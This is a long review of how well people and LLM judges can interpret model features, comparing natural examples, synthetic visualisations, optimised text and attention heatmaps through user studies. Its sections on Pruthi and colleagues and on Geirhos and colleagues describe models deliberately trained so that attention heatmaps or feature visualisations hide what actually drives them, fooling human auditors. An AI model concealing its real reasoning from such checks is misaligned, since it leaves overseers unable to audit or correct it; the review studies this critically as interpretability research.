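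Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, developed a new way of training SAEs and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the features were still interpretable. Three annotators from a university then followed the same procedure by hand for 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, each annotator read texts that activate it, summarised the pattern in a sentence, and predicted which of 15 new snippets would activate it, for a total of 450 predictions per person.

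The annotators gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini 97.8, 96.7 and 97.6 per cent of the time, with 10, 15 and 11 disagreements respectively. Jin and colleagues also scored each feature by the share of correct predictions, once with the person's answers and once with the model's. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, an average of 0.74.

Both numbers are easy to misread. A high rate of agreement means little if nearly all the snippets are inactive, because two judges will then agree on most snippets even if they disagree about the active ones. In both invented cases below, a person and a model disagree on 18 of 450 snippets.

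| | Active snippets are rare | Active snippets are common |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets each judge marks as active | 12 | 150 |
| Snippets both mark as active | 3 | 141 |
| Overall agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected if both marked at random | 95% | 56% |
| Of the snippets that either marked, share that both marked | 14% | 89% |

Jin and colleagues do not state how many of their snippets activated the features. The one sample question in their paper is for a feature that responds to words for round shapes, and five of the question's 15 snippets describe something round. If a third is typical, the study resembles the right-hand column, and 97 per cent is good agreement.

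The correlation looks like a much worse result, but it depends on how much the features differ from one another. GPT-5-mini's average score for these kinds of SAE was about 0.92, so most features were probably within an answer or two of each other. Consider five invented features with 15 questions each:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, model | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
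| Correct answers, person | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 12 |

The two disagree on one question about B and one about D, so they agree on 73 of 75, or 97.3 per cent. The correlation between their scores is 0.83. If both had got 14 right on E instead of 12, they would still agree 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation would fall to 0.17. A good judge could therefore still have a correlation of 0.74. That figure is also imprecise, because with only 30 features the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. GPT-5-mini can probably tell a very unclear feature from a clear one, but its ranking of the clear ones deserves little trust. The same caution applies to small differences between training methods, such as the average of 0.924 for the new SAEs and 0.921 for the ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues say in their abstract that the new method improves interpretability, but in their results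 section they say, more accurately, that it has no significant effect on this score.

The study reports only how often people matched the judge, but this gives a rough idea of how well they can predict activations. A person who disagrees with the judge on 3 per cent of questions can differ from it in accuracy by at most 3 points. If the judge was right about 92 per cent of the time on these 30 features, the annotators were right about 90 per cent of the time. If a third of the snippets were active, someone who had never seen the examples could be right 67 per cent of the time by always answering "inactive". Seeing a page of examples would then improve accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This estimate depends on both assumptions about the sample, and it comes from mostly easy questions. In the printed question, the only snippet likely to mislead a careful reader mentions the eleventh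 "round" of a racing series.

### Can the judge replace the person?

The practical case for LLM judges is overwhelming. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each takes ten million decisions, and at ten seconds per decision people would need about 28,000 hours. But a researcher who uses a judge's score as evidence about human understanding also needs three premises:

1. The judge agrees with people on the features for which someone has compared them.
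2. The agreement carries over to other features, models and tests.
3. If the judge can predict a feature's activations from a view, a person with the same view can too.

There is decent evidence that good judges agree with people. GPT-5-mini closely matched three annotators, fuzzing scores tracked human ratings, and Claude did well on much the same features in the intruder test as Paulo and Belrose did. But this agreement is specific to particular judges. On the same labels, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 8B as simulator, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude, so every score depends partly on the judge.

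It is much less clear whether the agreement carries over to other set-ups. The annotators in the *C2R* study saw 30 features from a single layer of a small model, with few difficult snippets. Jin and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini's scores with those of GPT-5 and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* has the same problem because it replaced human raters with two language models. Their agreement suggests that a third model would give similar ratings, but doesn't show whether a person would. Van der Ben and colleagues found that automated scores shift with the wording of instructions and the choice of model, which is another reason to repeat the human check for each new set-up. Most teams could manage a check with 30 features and three annotators, and could deliberately include rare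 features and near misses in the sample.

The inference from what a judge can predict to what a person can predict has the least support, and it can be wrong in either direction. A model that has learned to read base64 could easily apply the label "base64 that encodes ordinary text", while most people would need a decoder. But people predicted activations from descriptions better than GPT-4 did in 2023, and Paulo and Belrose beat Claude on most features in the intruder test, so a feature with a low automated score may still be easy for people. A direct test would give people and a judge the same label and the same passages, then compare both sets of predictions with the feature's real activations. *C2R* came close to this test, but its annotators used descriptions they had written themselves, while GPT-5-mini used descriptions written by a language model.

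## Natural examples against synthetic images in vision models

The annotators in the *C2R* study could predict fairly well which new texts would activate a feature after reading some of its examples. But they all saw the same kind of examples, so the study did not test whether another view would have helped them more. Researchers have compared views for image models, where people usually look at either natural examples or synthetic visualisations. Natural examples are the photographs in a collection that activate a unit most strongly. Synthetic visualisations are pictures that a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. These pictures tend to look noisy, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking ones.

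There was good reason to expect synthetic images to be the better guide to what activates a unit, because an optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Photographs of dogs show eyes and faces together, so a viewer who sees twenty of them can't tell which of the two activates the unit, just as twenty basketball box scores could not separate "basketball" from "statistics".

### Choosing between two photographs

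Borowski and colleagues compared the two views on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It slides small filters across an image, and the researchers treated each filter as a unit and averaged its responses over the whole image. In the main version of the test, a question went like this:

1. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. These references are either all natural or all synthetic. In a control condition there are none.
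2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range.
3. The participant picks the one she thinks activates the unit strongly, and marks her confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

Ten people who knew image networks took part in the first experiment. They answered correctly 92 per cent of the time (±2 points) with photographs as references and 82 per cent (±4 points) with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so photographs raised accuracy by about 42 points and synthetic images by about 32. Synthetic images therefore helped a great deal, but less than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. Participants also reached correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs and felt more certain of them.

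A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of references. With nine strong and nine weak images, participants scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic pictures. With a single strong image, they scored 73 and 64 per cent. The extra references added 18 points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic pictures. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. This is relevant to text features, because pages of top examples show only text that activates the feature.

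Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how intuitively the synthetic pictures for three units explained the photographs that activate those units. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, and a few people called the pictures exhausting to understand. Yet the same kind of picture raised accuracy by about 32 points in the first experiment, so a visualisation can improve accuracy substantially even when people are indifferent to it.

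One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on real images. That is a fair answer for anyone with that aim, but it leaves open whether natural examples or synthetic images would better help someone predict the network's response to unusual inputs.

### Covering part of a photograph

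A participant can tell a photograph of a dog from one of a car without knowing whether the unit responds to eyes or to faces. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore set participants a harder task, again using InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy that activates the unit more. If synthetic images isolate the cause of the activation, people who have seen them should do especially well.

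The study tested five conditions, each with a separate group of 50 Mechanical Turk workers, so practice with one view could not improve scores with another. The conditions included natural references, synthetic references, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures, and photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most.

| References | Choosing between two photographs (first experiment) | Choosing between two covered copies |
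|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Photographs and synthetic pictures | Not tested | 66–67% |
| Blurred photographs | Not tested | 66–67% |

For synthetic pictures,

measured helpfulness = 68 − 60 = 8 percentage points

The two accuracies have margins of error of 4 and 3 points, so the margin on the difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the true gain is probably between 3 and 13 points. The paper's results section gives 67 per cent instead of 68, which would make the gain 7 points. The other three views gained 6 or 7 points. Synthetic pictures therefore beat photographs by one or two points, well within the margin of error, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the four views.

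The baseline matters far more here than in the first test. Comparing 68 per cent with chance would give a gain of 18 points, more than double the real gain. People without references can guess that a network trained to recognise objects responds to the main object, and that a patch over blank sky has little effect. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave 63 per cent, as did always choosing the copy with the patch over the plainer area. The views therefore added only about 4 or 5 points to what a person could score with either rule.

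Worker carelessness probably doesn't explain the small gains, since two authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The result for blurred photographs is more informative, because those references showed people exactly which part of each example mattered, and this made no difference. Perhaps people had trouble finding the same thing in a new photograph, or perhaps many of the units respond to something that people don't recognise even when looking at it.

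Photographs were clearly better than synthetic images for telling strongly activating images from weakly activating ones, but neither was better for finding the part of an image responsible for the activation. No result in either test favoured synthetic images by more than the margin of error.

### Other networks and other units

Both tests used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. Accuracy with natural references was around 80 per cent for every network, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Participants were more accurate with natural references than with synthetic ones for all seven networks tested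 with both. The other two networks, both vision transformers, had no synthetic condition because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.

The finding that scale does not help should not be applied to language models, because the networks tested had only 6.8 to 89 million parameters. Even the largest was smaller than SmolLM2 135M, the very small language model in the intruder test.

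A harder version of the test gives a more useful result for text. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took the test photographs from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy with extreme photographs were not reliably easy with the harder ones. The 92 per cent in the first experiment therefore measures how well people separate the extremes, and is only weak evidence of how well they understand a unit's behaviour in between.

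Most of these units were neurons or whole filters, which can be polysemantic. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether learned directions are easier to recognise. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rewrites activations as a sum of directions, but allows no negative numbers anywhere. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, all with natural images, and analysed the answers of 392.

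| Network | Weak references | Neurons | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50 | Similar subject to the strong ones | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | Similar subject to the strong ones | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

Learned directions did better each time, which agrees with the ratings of language-model features. But the gap is modest compared with the one between neurons and SAE features in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The networks and the measures both differ, so several explanations are possible. One is that choosing between two images is an easy test. Even when a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, a participant can still reject a photograph of a beach.

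The second column of the table covers a related shortcut. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer correctly by noticing what the unit does not respond to. For example, if the weak references all showed monkeys, a participant could reject the photograph of a monkey without finding any pattern in the strong references. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose weak references with subjects similar to those in the strong ones, but they think this only partly solved the problem.

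Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut raises scores. They replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Without the shortcut, participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 53 per cent for a vision transformer and 60 per cent for ResNet50. In the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, participants had scored 80 per cent for the transformer and 83 per cent for ResNet50. Subtracting the new baselines puts the transformer ahead, with a gain of 27 points against 23.

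To avoid the shortcut, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used a task with only one test image. Participants studied an SAE feature and then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought it fires. Random clicking scores 50 on average and a perfect click scores 100. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report this part separately, with 228 participants, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* The median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, so people can often locate an SAE feature in a new image. But every participant saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the scores which of these helped.

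This is the image task that most resembles marking the tokens on which a text feature fires. Networks whose features respond to small, compact regions had higher scores, although the rank correlation of 0.91 comes from only six networks. If something similar holds for text, people should find it easier to mark activations for a feature that fires on one word than for one that responds weakly across a whole paragraph.

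### Synthetic pictures that do not match the unit

A synthetic picture can be clear and still misrepresent what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering InceptionV1. They added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a picture under optimisation. Depending on the classifier's output, a new unit copies either an existing unit that responds to feathers, for photographs, or one that responds to doughnuts, during optimisation. The new unit's synthetic visualisation therefore shows a doughnut, although no photograph of a doughnut activates it. After similar changes to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

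Because few people will encounter a network doctored in this way, the same study also examined ordinary networks. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic pictures mostly activated different units. They also proved that nobody can guarantee the reliability of such pictures without already knowing a lot about the network.

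The study had no human participants, but its results may explain why people predicted less well with synthetic images. The optimiser can use anything that raises a unit's activation, including combinations that never occur in photographs. A person who learns such a combination knows something true about the unit, but it may not help them predict the unit's response to a real image.

Natural examples cannot fail in this way, because they are ordinary inputs. They fail when the collection is too narrow, as when neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about song meanings on Quora. Synthetic inputs were supposed to solve that problem, so it makes sense to ask whether they do for text.

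### Optimised text

Optimisation is harder with text because text is discrete. A program can make a pixel slightly darker and check whether the activation rises, but it can't move a word a little way from "points" towards "rebounds". It can instead optimise the vectors that represent the words, which can change smoothly, and then replace each vector with the nearest real token, but this replacement can lose most of the activation.

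Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had some success with small models. They let each position hold a blend of words during optimisation and pushed the blend towards a single word. The resulting phrases activated neurons more strongly than phrases found by a simple corpus search. The corpus search made one neuron look like a neuron for horse racing, but the optimised phrase also contained words about motorbike racing. A viewer with only the corpus examples would have described the neuron too narrowly, as did the viewer who wrote "basketball" for the sports-statistics feature.

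In the interactive article *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt the image methods to BERT, a much larger model. Thompson and colleagues describe that attempt as unsuccessful. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, concludes that text generated this way often consists of nonsensical patterns that are difficult to analyse on their own, and calls for a thorough evaluation of the approach.

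The later method by Thompson and colleagues, which swaps whole tokens and penalises improbable text, improves on this but still has to trade readability for effectiveness. In one test, the method searched for 12-token prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict "dog" next, without using that word. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and a typical 12-token stretch of Pythia's training text has a perplexity of about 40. One prompt, with a perplexity of 91, was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which a person can more or less follow. A much more effective prompt had a perplexity of 6,718 and began "canine not running", followed by brackets, punctuation and "shown standing1".

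A reader may learn little from even a fluent prompt. For one neuron, the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". The neuron might respond to entertainment, advertising, lists of media or the trademark sign. To narrow this down, Thompson and colleagues replaced each token in turn with alternatives and coloured it by how far the replacements could lower the activation. The colouring works roughly as the patches did for photographs. It showed that this neuron depends on words well before the end of the prompt. A reader would still need to compare several different prompts to see what they have in common.

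Optimised text, like top examples, leaves out the text that activates a neuron more weakly. The neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" does so mainly at activations above 5, while many other prompts produce activations up to 5. A program that maximises activation will miss those prompts, so the neuron will seem to have only one meaning.

Recent work has moved from neurons to SAE features. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) builds several groups of prompts from likely next words, keeping the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves each group separately by swapping tokens, which gives the reader varied prompts instead of small changes to a single one. On features from Gemma 2 2B, the method consistently outperformed three earlier ones. A run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, which is convenient for a handful of features, but 100,000 features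 would take about 2,200 hours. One pass over a corpus can supply examples for all of them.

Researchers usually measure success in this work by how strongly a feature activates, but the image studies show why this is a poor substitute for a test on people. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, yet people predicted activations less well after seeing them than after seeing photographs. A limited search found no experiment in which some people predict a language model feature's activations from optimised text and others from corpus examples.

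### What carries over from images to text

Without such an experiment, a designer choosing a view for a language model can only argue from the image results. These are some evidence that corpus examples will help readers more than optimised text. They are much weaker evidence that the gain will be as large as it was with photographs, which raised accuracy from about 50 to 92 per cent.

Text is discrete and synthetic text is hard to read, and both of these favour corpus examples. People can still pick out a texture or the shape of an ear in a strange synthetic picture, but they can recognise much less in a string of brackets and word fragments. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people gave more consistent answers with photographs because photographs are familiar, and most readers are at least as used to ordinary sentences. Better methods could bring synthetic text closer to ordinary writing.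 One method in *ContextBench*, for example, keeps the tokens responsible for the activation and has another model rewrite the words around them. The closer the text comes to ordinary writing, the less the image results apply to it, because nobody tested synthetic pictures that could pass for photographs.

Snippets are unlikely to help as much as photographs did, because they take longer to read. Participants in the covering test took roughly 4 to 9 seconds per question, although most of them had nine reference images in front of them. Nine snippets of 32 tokens, the length in Paulo and Belrose's test, come to about 220 words, which take nearly a minute to read. A hurried reader will look only at the highlighted words and miss the context. Optimised text could have an advantage here, because a prompt is only 10 or 12 tokens long. But people took longer to use synthetic pictures than photographs,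 even though there were no more of them, so a short and puzzling prompt may not save much time.

In the image tests, the image contained everything that influenced the unit, but a text feature may depend on a word several paragraphs earlier. Corpus examples cut to short snippets can therefore leave out the cause of the activation. An optimised prompt avoids this problem because the feature fires on the prompt alone. But a prompt of a dozen tokens is too short to show a pattern that takes a paragraph to develop, such as a change of speaker in a long dialogue. Corpus examples can show such a pattern if they include enough text, though people then have even more to read.

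Participants in the image tests also mostly gave one answer about a whole photograph, whereas a text feature has a separate activation at every token. The interesting mistakes often concern small distinctions, such as whether the sports-statistics feature fires on "31" or on "points". The covering test is closer to such questions than the choice between two photographs is, and in that test the views added only 6 to 8 points. Results might be somewhat better for text, because a researcher can change a single word and leave the rest intact, while a square patch hides whatever is under it.

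The most serious gap in the argument is that every test image in these studies was a photograph, sometimes with a patch on it. The preference for natural examples probably carries over to predicting how a feature behaves on ordinary text. But people also study features to find out what a model does with misspellings, odd formatting and prompts written to trick it. A reader who had seen only well-edited sentences would have little reason to expect the "for example" neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied to react to "exmaple". Optimised text might well be more helpful for predicting how features respond to such inputs, but the image experiments provide no evidence either way.

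## Attention heatmaps and the people who read them

An attention heatmap marks the words the model drew on most while processing a single text, whereas top examples and optimised text show how one feature behaves across many texts. People usually look at a heatmap to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

### From attention weights to a picture

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head has a weight for every pair of tokens, so an abstract of 200 tokens produces 144 × 200 × 200 weights, or about 5.8 million. A heatmap of the abstract shows 200 numbers. Getting from one to the other takes several choices:

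1. Choose a layer, often the last.
2. Choose the token whose attention to show. BERT adds a special token to each text, and a classifier built on BERT bases its answer on that token's final vector, so the weights this token gives to the words are a natural choice.
3. Average the weights over the layer's heads, or pick one head.
4. Rescale the numbers until the differences are visible.
5. Turn each number into a colour, a brightness, the length of a bar or something similar.

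Averaging can hide a great deal. Suppose a model sorts match reports into men's and women's sport, and it reads "She scored 31 points". In a layer with four heads, the special token might divide its attention like this (the numbers are invented):

| | She | scored | 31 | points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Head C | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
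| Head D | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Head A attends almost entirely to "She", the one word that determines the answer, while the other three heads give it almost no attention. Averaging across the heads makes it look as if the model draws about equally on all four words.

Averaging over heads can also hide a sharply focused head in a real model. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. Words that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr", received 13.9 per cent of the attention averaged over heads, but 99.7 per cent in the head that attended to them most. In a layer of 12 heads, one head can add at most 8.3 percentage points to the average. The team had modified this BERT so that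 gender words and other words could not exchange information, and the gap may differ in an ordinary BERT. Kim and Yacef (2021), in *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations*, also warn that averaging a transformer's attention weights dilutes the signal and ignores how the layers interact.

Rescaling can then exaggerate the remaining differences. If the colours in the example ran from white for the lowest average to dark for the highest, "She" would be dark and "31" white, although their averages differ by only 0.04. In *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021), the attention scores for the sentences of a medical record varied too little to make a useful heatmap, so the researchers deliberately spread them out with a quantile transformation, which fits the scores to a bell curve while keeping their order. A doctor can tell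 from the resulting heatmap which sentences scored higher, but not whether the differences were large.

The last choice is how to display the numbers. Attention was first used in machine translation, and *AttViz* (2020) traces the early pictures to that field, where researchers drew a grid with the input words along one side and the output words along the other. For classifiers, researchers more often mark the words themselves. *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) considers doing this with colour, bold or italic type, underlining and text size. Colour worked well in its preliminary experiments, though it can cause trouble for colour-blind readers. Text of varying size was often hard to read.

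### Displays that keep the heads apart

Some tools show the heads separately instead of averaging them. Jesse Vig's BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), draws a grid with a thumbnail for each head and a row for each layer. Users can click on a thumbnail to see the tokens. The tool in *SANVis* (2019) gives each head its own bar beside a word and groups heads with similar patterns into piles. AttentionViz, a 2023 tool by Yeh and colleagues, also lets users inspect attention across layers and heads.

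*DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) presents a tool that summarises BERT's 144 attention heads as a grid of circles. A circle is redder if the head attends to words that carry sentiment or matter to the prediction, and bluer if the head's links match the grammar of the sentence. The circle's size shows the head's "importance". Clicking on a head shows its attention weights as lines between words, with stronger lines for larger weights.

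The evidence that Dodrio helps anyone comes from three case studies by its developers. In one, they took a sentence from a film review in which "it" refers to "film", opened a head that the tool had coloured as related to meaning, and found that "it" attended strongly to "film". This is a nice illustration but weak evidence about the head, because the sentence has only 24 words. If each of the 144 heads picked one of those words at random for "it" to attend to, about six heads would pick "film". The developers would need to test many more sentences to show that this head links pronouns to the right nouns.

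In another case study, all the circles for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, came out the same size, and a caption concludes that all the heads are important. But the tool's default measure of importance is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over the texts in a dataset. A head that always put all its attention on a full stop would get the highest possible score, whether or not the model's answer depended on that head. The uniform circles show that every head concentrates its attention. The display can mislead readers who take "important" in its ordinary sense, because they would expect removing any head to harm the model, and the circles are no evidence of that.

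Wang and colleagues describe the tool as a source of hypotheses for later experiments. They say that little work has tested how effective such tools are, and they planned a user study.

Feedback from outside experts on BertViz, Dodrio or AttentionViz can improve on case studies by showing whether people who didn't build the tool can use it and which displays confuse them. Experts may also notice patterns that the developers missed. But an expert who says that a head tracks pronouns has usually seen only a handful of sentences, and there is no known correct answer to check her claim against. She may also know from earlier papers which patterns to expect, so it is hard to say how much she learned from the tool. A better test would have two groups study a head for the same amount of time, one with the tool and one with plain tables of attention weights, and then predict which word the head will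 attend to in new sentences. Even if the group with the tool did clearly better, that would not show that the tool helps people predict the model's answers.

### Whether the marked words drive the prediction

Most people who read a heatmap do want to know about the answer. Since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, researchers have disputed whether attention weights can explain it. Jain and Wallace searched for other attention weights that led trained models to the same predictions. If very different weights give the same answer, the original ones seem a poor explanation of it. Pruthi and colleagues find this unconvincing because there are so many possible sets of weights that some are bound to give the same answer, and because the model never produces these alternatives itself, so nobody would see them in a heatmap.

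Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the original paper with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They trained a second model whose attention differed as much as possible from the first model's, and used it to study when attention can serve as a plausible explanation. Carvallo and colleagues cite their paper as supporting attention as an explanation under certain conditions.

Researchers can run a user study without settling this dispute, but they have to state what they assume about it. A heatmap can mislead a reader when the marked words had little to do with the prediction, and even one that marks the right words may not improve her performance on the task. If she only rates how helpful the marks seem, her ratings may not reveal either problem.

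Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated the first problem on people. They trained models to keep using gender words while giving them almost no attention, by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − total attention on gender words)

λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With no attention on gender words the penalty is zero. At 50 per cent it is 0.69λ, and at 99 per cent it is 4.6λ. Training therefore pushes attention away from these words, but nothing in the formula discourages the model from using gender in some other way.

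The model in the human study was a BiLSTM with a single layer of attention on top, not a transformer. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions. The penalty cut the model's attention on gender words from 50.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, but the model still told surgeons from physicians correctly about 96 per cent of the time. A BiLSTM trained on biographies without the gender words was right only 93.3 per cent of the time, so the penalised model must still have been using gender.

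It could do so because a BiLSTM passes information along the sentence before it applies attention. In "Ms. X practices medicine", the vector for "practices" can already contain information about "Ms." when attention is applied. In a related task, identifying a person's gender, the model was still right more than 99 per cent of the time after the researchers set the attention on gender words to exactly zero. Transformers also mix information between words in every layer, so a dark patch in a last-layer heatmap marks a position whose information may have come from another word.

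For each of three models, three graduate students who did not know about the project looked at 50 biographies with the words shaded according to the model's attention. One model was ordinary, one had been trained as just described, and one used the method of Wiegreffe and Pinter. For each biography, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. At the end of each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the shaded words captured what influenced the model's predictions.

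| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the shading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to hide its use of gender | 0% | 2.67 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models relied on gender for their accuracy, so the zeros are a serious failure for anyone who hoped to audit a model by reading its heatmaps. The study is tiny, though. Each rating averages three answers, and the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. The 66 per cent figure also doesn't measure accuracy, since the model would probably have given the same answer to most biographies even if they had contained no gender words.

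The students agreed with each other almost perfectly, as one would expect if they all just checked whether a word like "Ms." was shaded. The instructions encouraged this, because students were told that the highlighting marks words thought to be responsible for the prediction, and their alternative to "yes" was "no reason to suspect" an influence. A fourth set without shading would have shown what the students already believed about such models. Still, a working auditor would probably read the shading the same way.

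The students gave a low rating to the third model, whose attention fell mostly on a single uninformative word. They mostly accepted the second model, whose attention fell on words like "medicine", which look like sensible reasons for predicting "physician". People can evidently spot a heatmap that makes no sense, but the students had no way to tell when a sensible-looking one was misleading.

Someone had to train the model to do this, using a penalty that ordinary training does not include. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues had to alter an image network to make a unit's picture show a doughnut. Pruthi and colleagues showed that their method also works on BERT, but they did not show BERT's heatmaps to anyone. BERT's attention on gender words fell below 0.001 per cent, even in the head that attended to them most, while accuracy stayed around 97 per cent.

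### Five medical experts and a thousand articles

The fullest study of people reading a transformer's attention is by Carvallo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the subject for years. At IEEE VIS's *2nd Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2019), Parra, Valdivieso, Carvallo and others presented *Analyzing the Design Space for Visualizing Neural Attention in Text Classification*, which covers the design choices in displaying attention on a text. The workshop asked for interactive articles that explain a technique visually. Readers of such an article can judge the options for themselves, but the format does not require measuring how well they understand them. In a project plan, *Harnessing Information Visualization and Interactivity to Develop Interfaces for Explainable AI*, the same group criticised research on explanations for neglecting the people who use them, and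 promised user studies with physicians.

Carvallo and colleagues ran their study on Epistemonikos, a website that many doctors use to find medical evidence. Doctors there sort research articles by type, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. The team trained a transformer called XLNet to do the same, and its precision and recall on 18,854 test articles both averaged 0.97. A browser extension showed each expert the abstract, XLNet's predicted type and the probability of that prediction. In three of the four conditions, it also showed each word's averaged last-layer attention, as a coloured background, darker lettering or a bar. In the fourth, the abstract appeared as plain text.

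Five experts from different specialties each classified 200 articles. After every article, they rated the stated probability and the marked words. The table gives the mean ratings for the marked words on the 1-to-5 scale. A dash means the paper gives the mean only in a chart.

| Type of article | Background colour | Darker lettering | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
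| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

These ratings are low for a scale whose midpoint is 3. The stated probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, and the way the words were marked did not significantly affect its rating. One likely reason is that the probability came with a predicted type that was nearly always correct, so an expert who could accept the prediction had little use for coloured words. The low ratings may therefore reflect how easy the task was as much as how useful attention is.

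The scores may also reflect the averaging of attention across heads. If the heads in XLNet's last layer attend to different things, the experts saw a blend that no single head produced. The study didn't test one carefully chosen head or words marked at random. If random marks had also scored about 2, the attention weights would have been no help to the experts.

The team was surprised that people preferred colour to bars, because people read lengths more precisely than shades. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, a university lab's summary of how accurately people read different visual encodings, also describes brightness and saturation as weak for estimating values. But it adds that the best encoding depends on the purpose, including how precisely people must read the values and how quickly they must take in the information. A doctor skimming an abstract for two or three telling words needs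 to find them quickly, without having to distinguish a weight of 0.04 from 0.05. Coloured patches probably help her do that better than a row of bars under every line.

Carvallo and colleagues also used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. Lower scores are better except for performance, where the experts rated how well they thought they did.

| | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Performance |
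|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker lettering | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bar | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Background colour scored lowest for demand and effort, and plain text had the lowest frustration and the highest performance. The team suggests that plain text did well because the experts were used to it. I wouldn't conclude much from any of these differences, because there were only five participants.

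The standard deviations range from 11 to 31 points. If each of the five experts filled in the questionnaire once per condition, a mean with a standard deviation of 27 has a standard error of 27/√5, or about 12 points. That is larger than the 9-point gap in mental demand between background colour and plain text.

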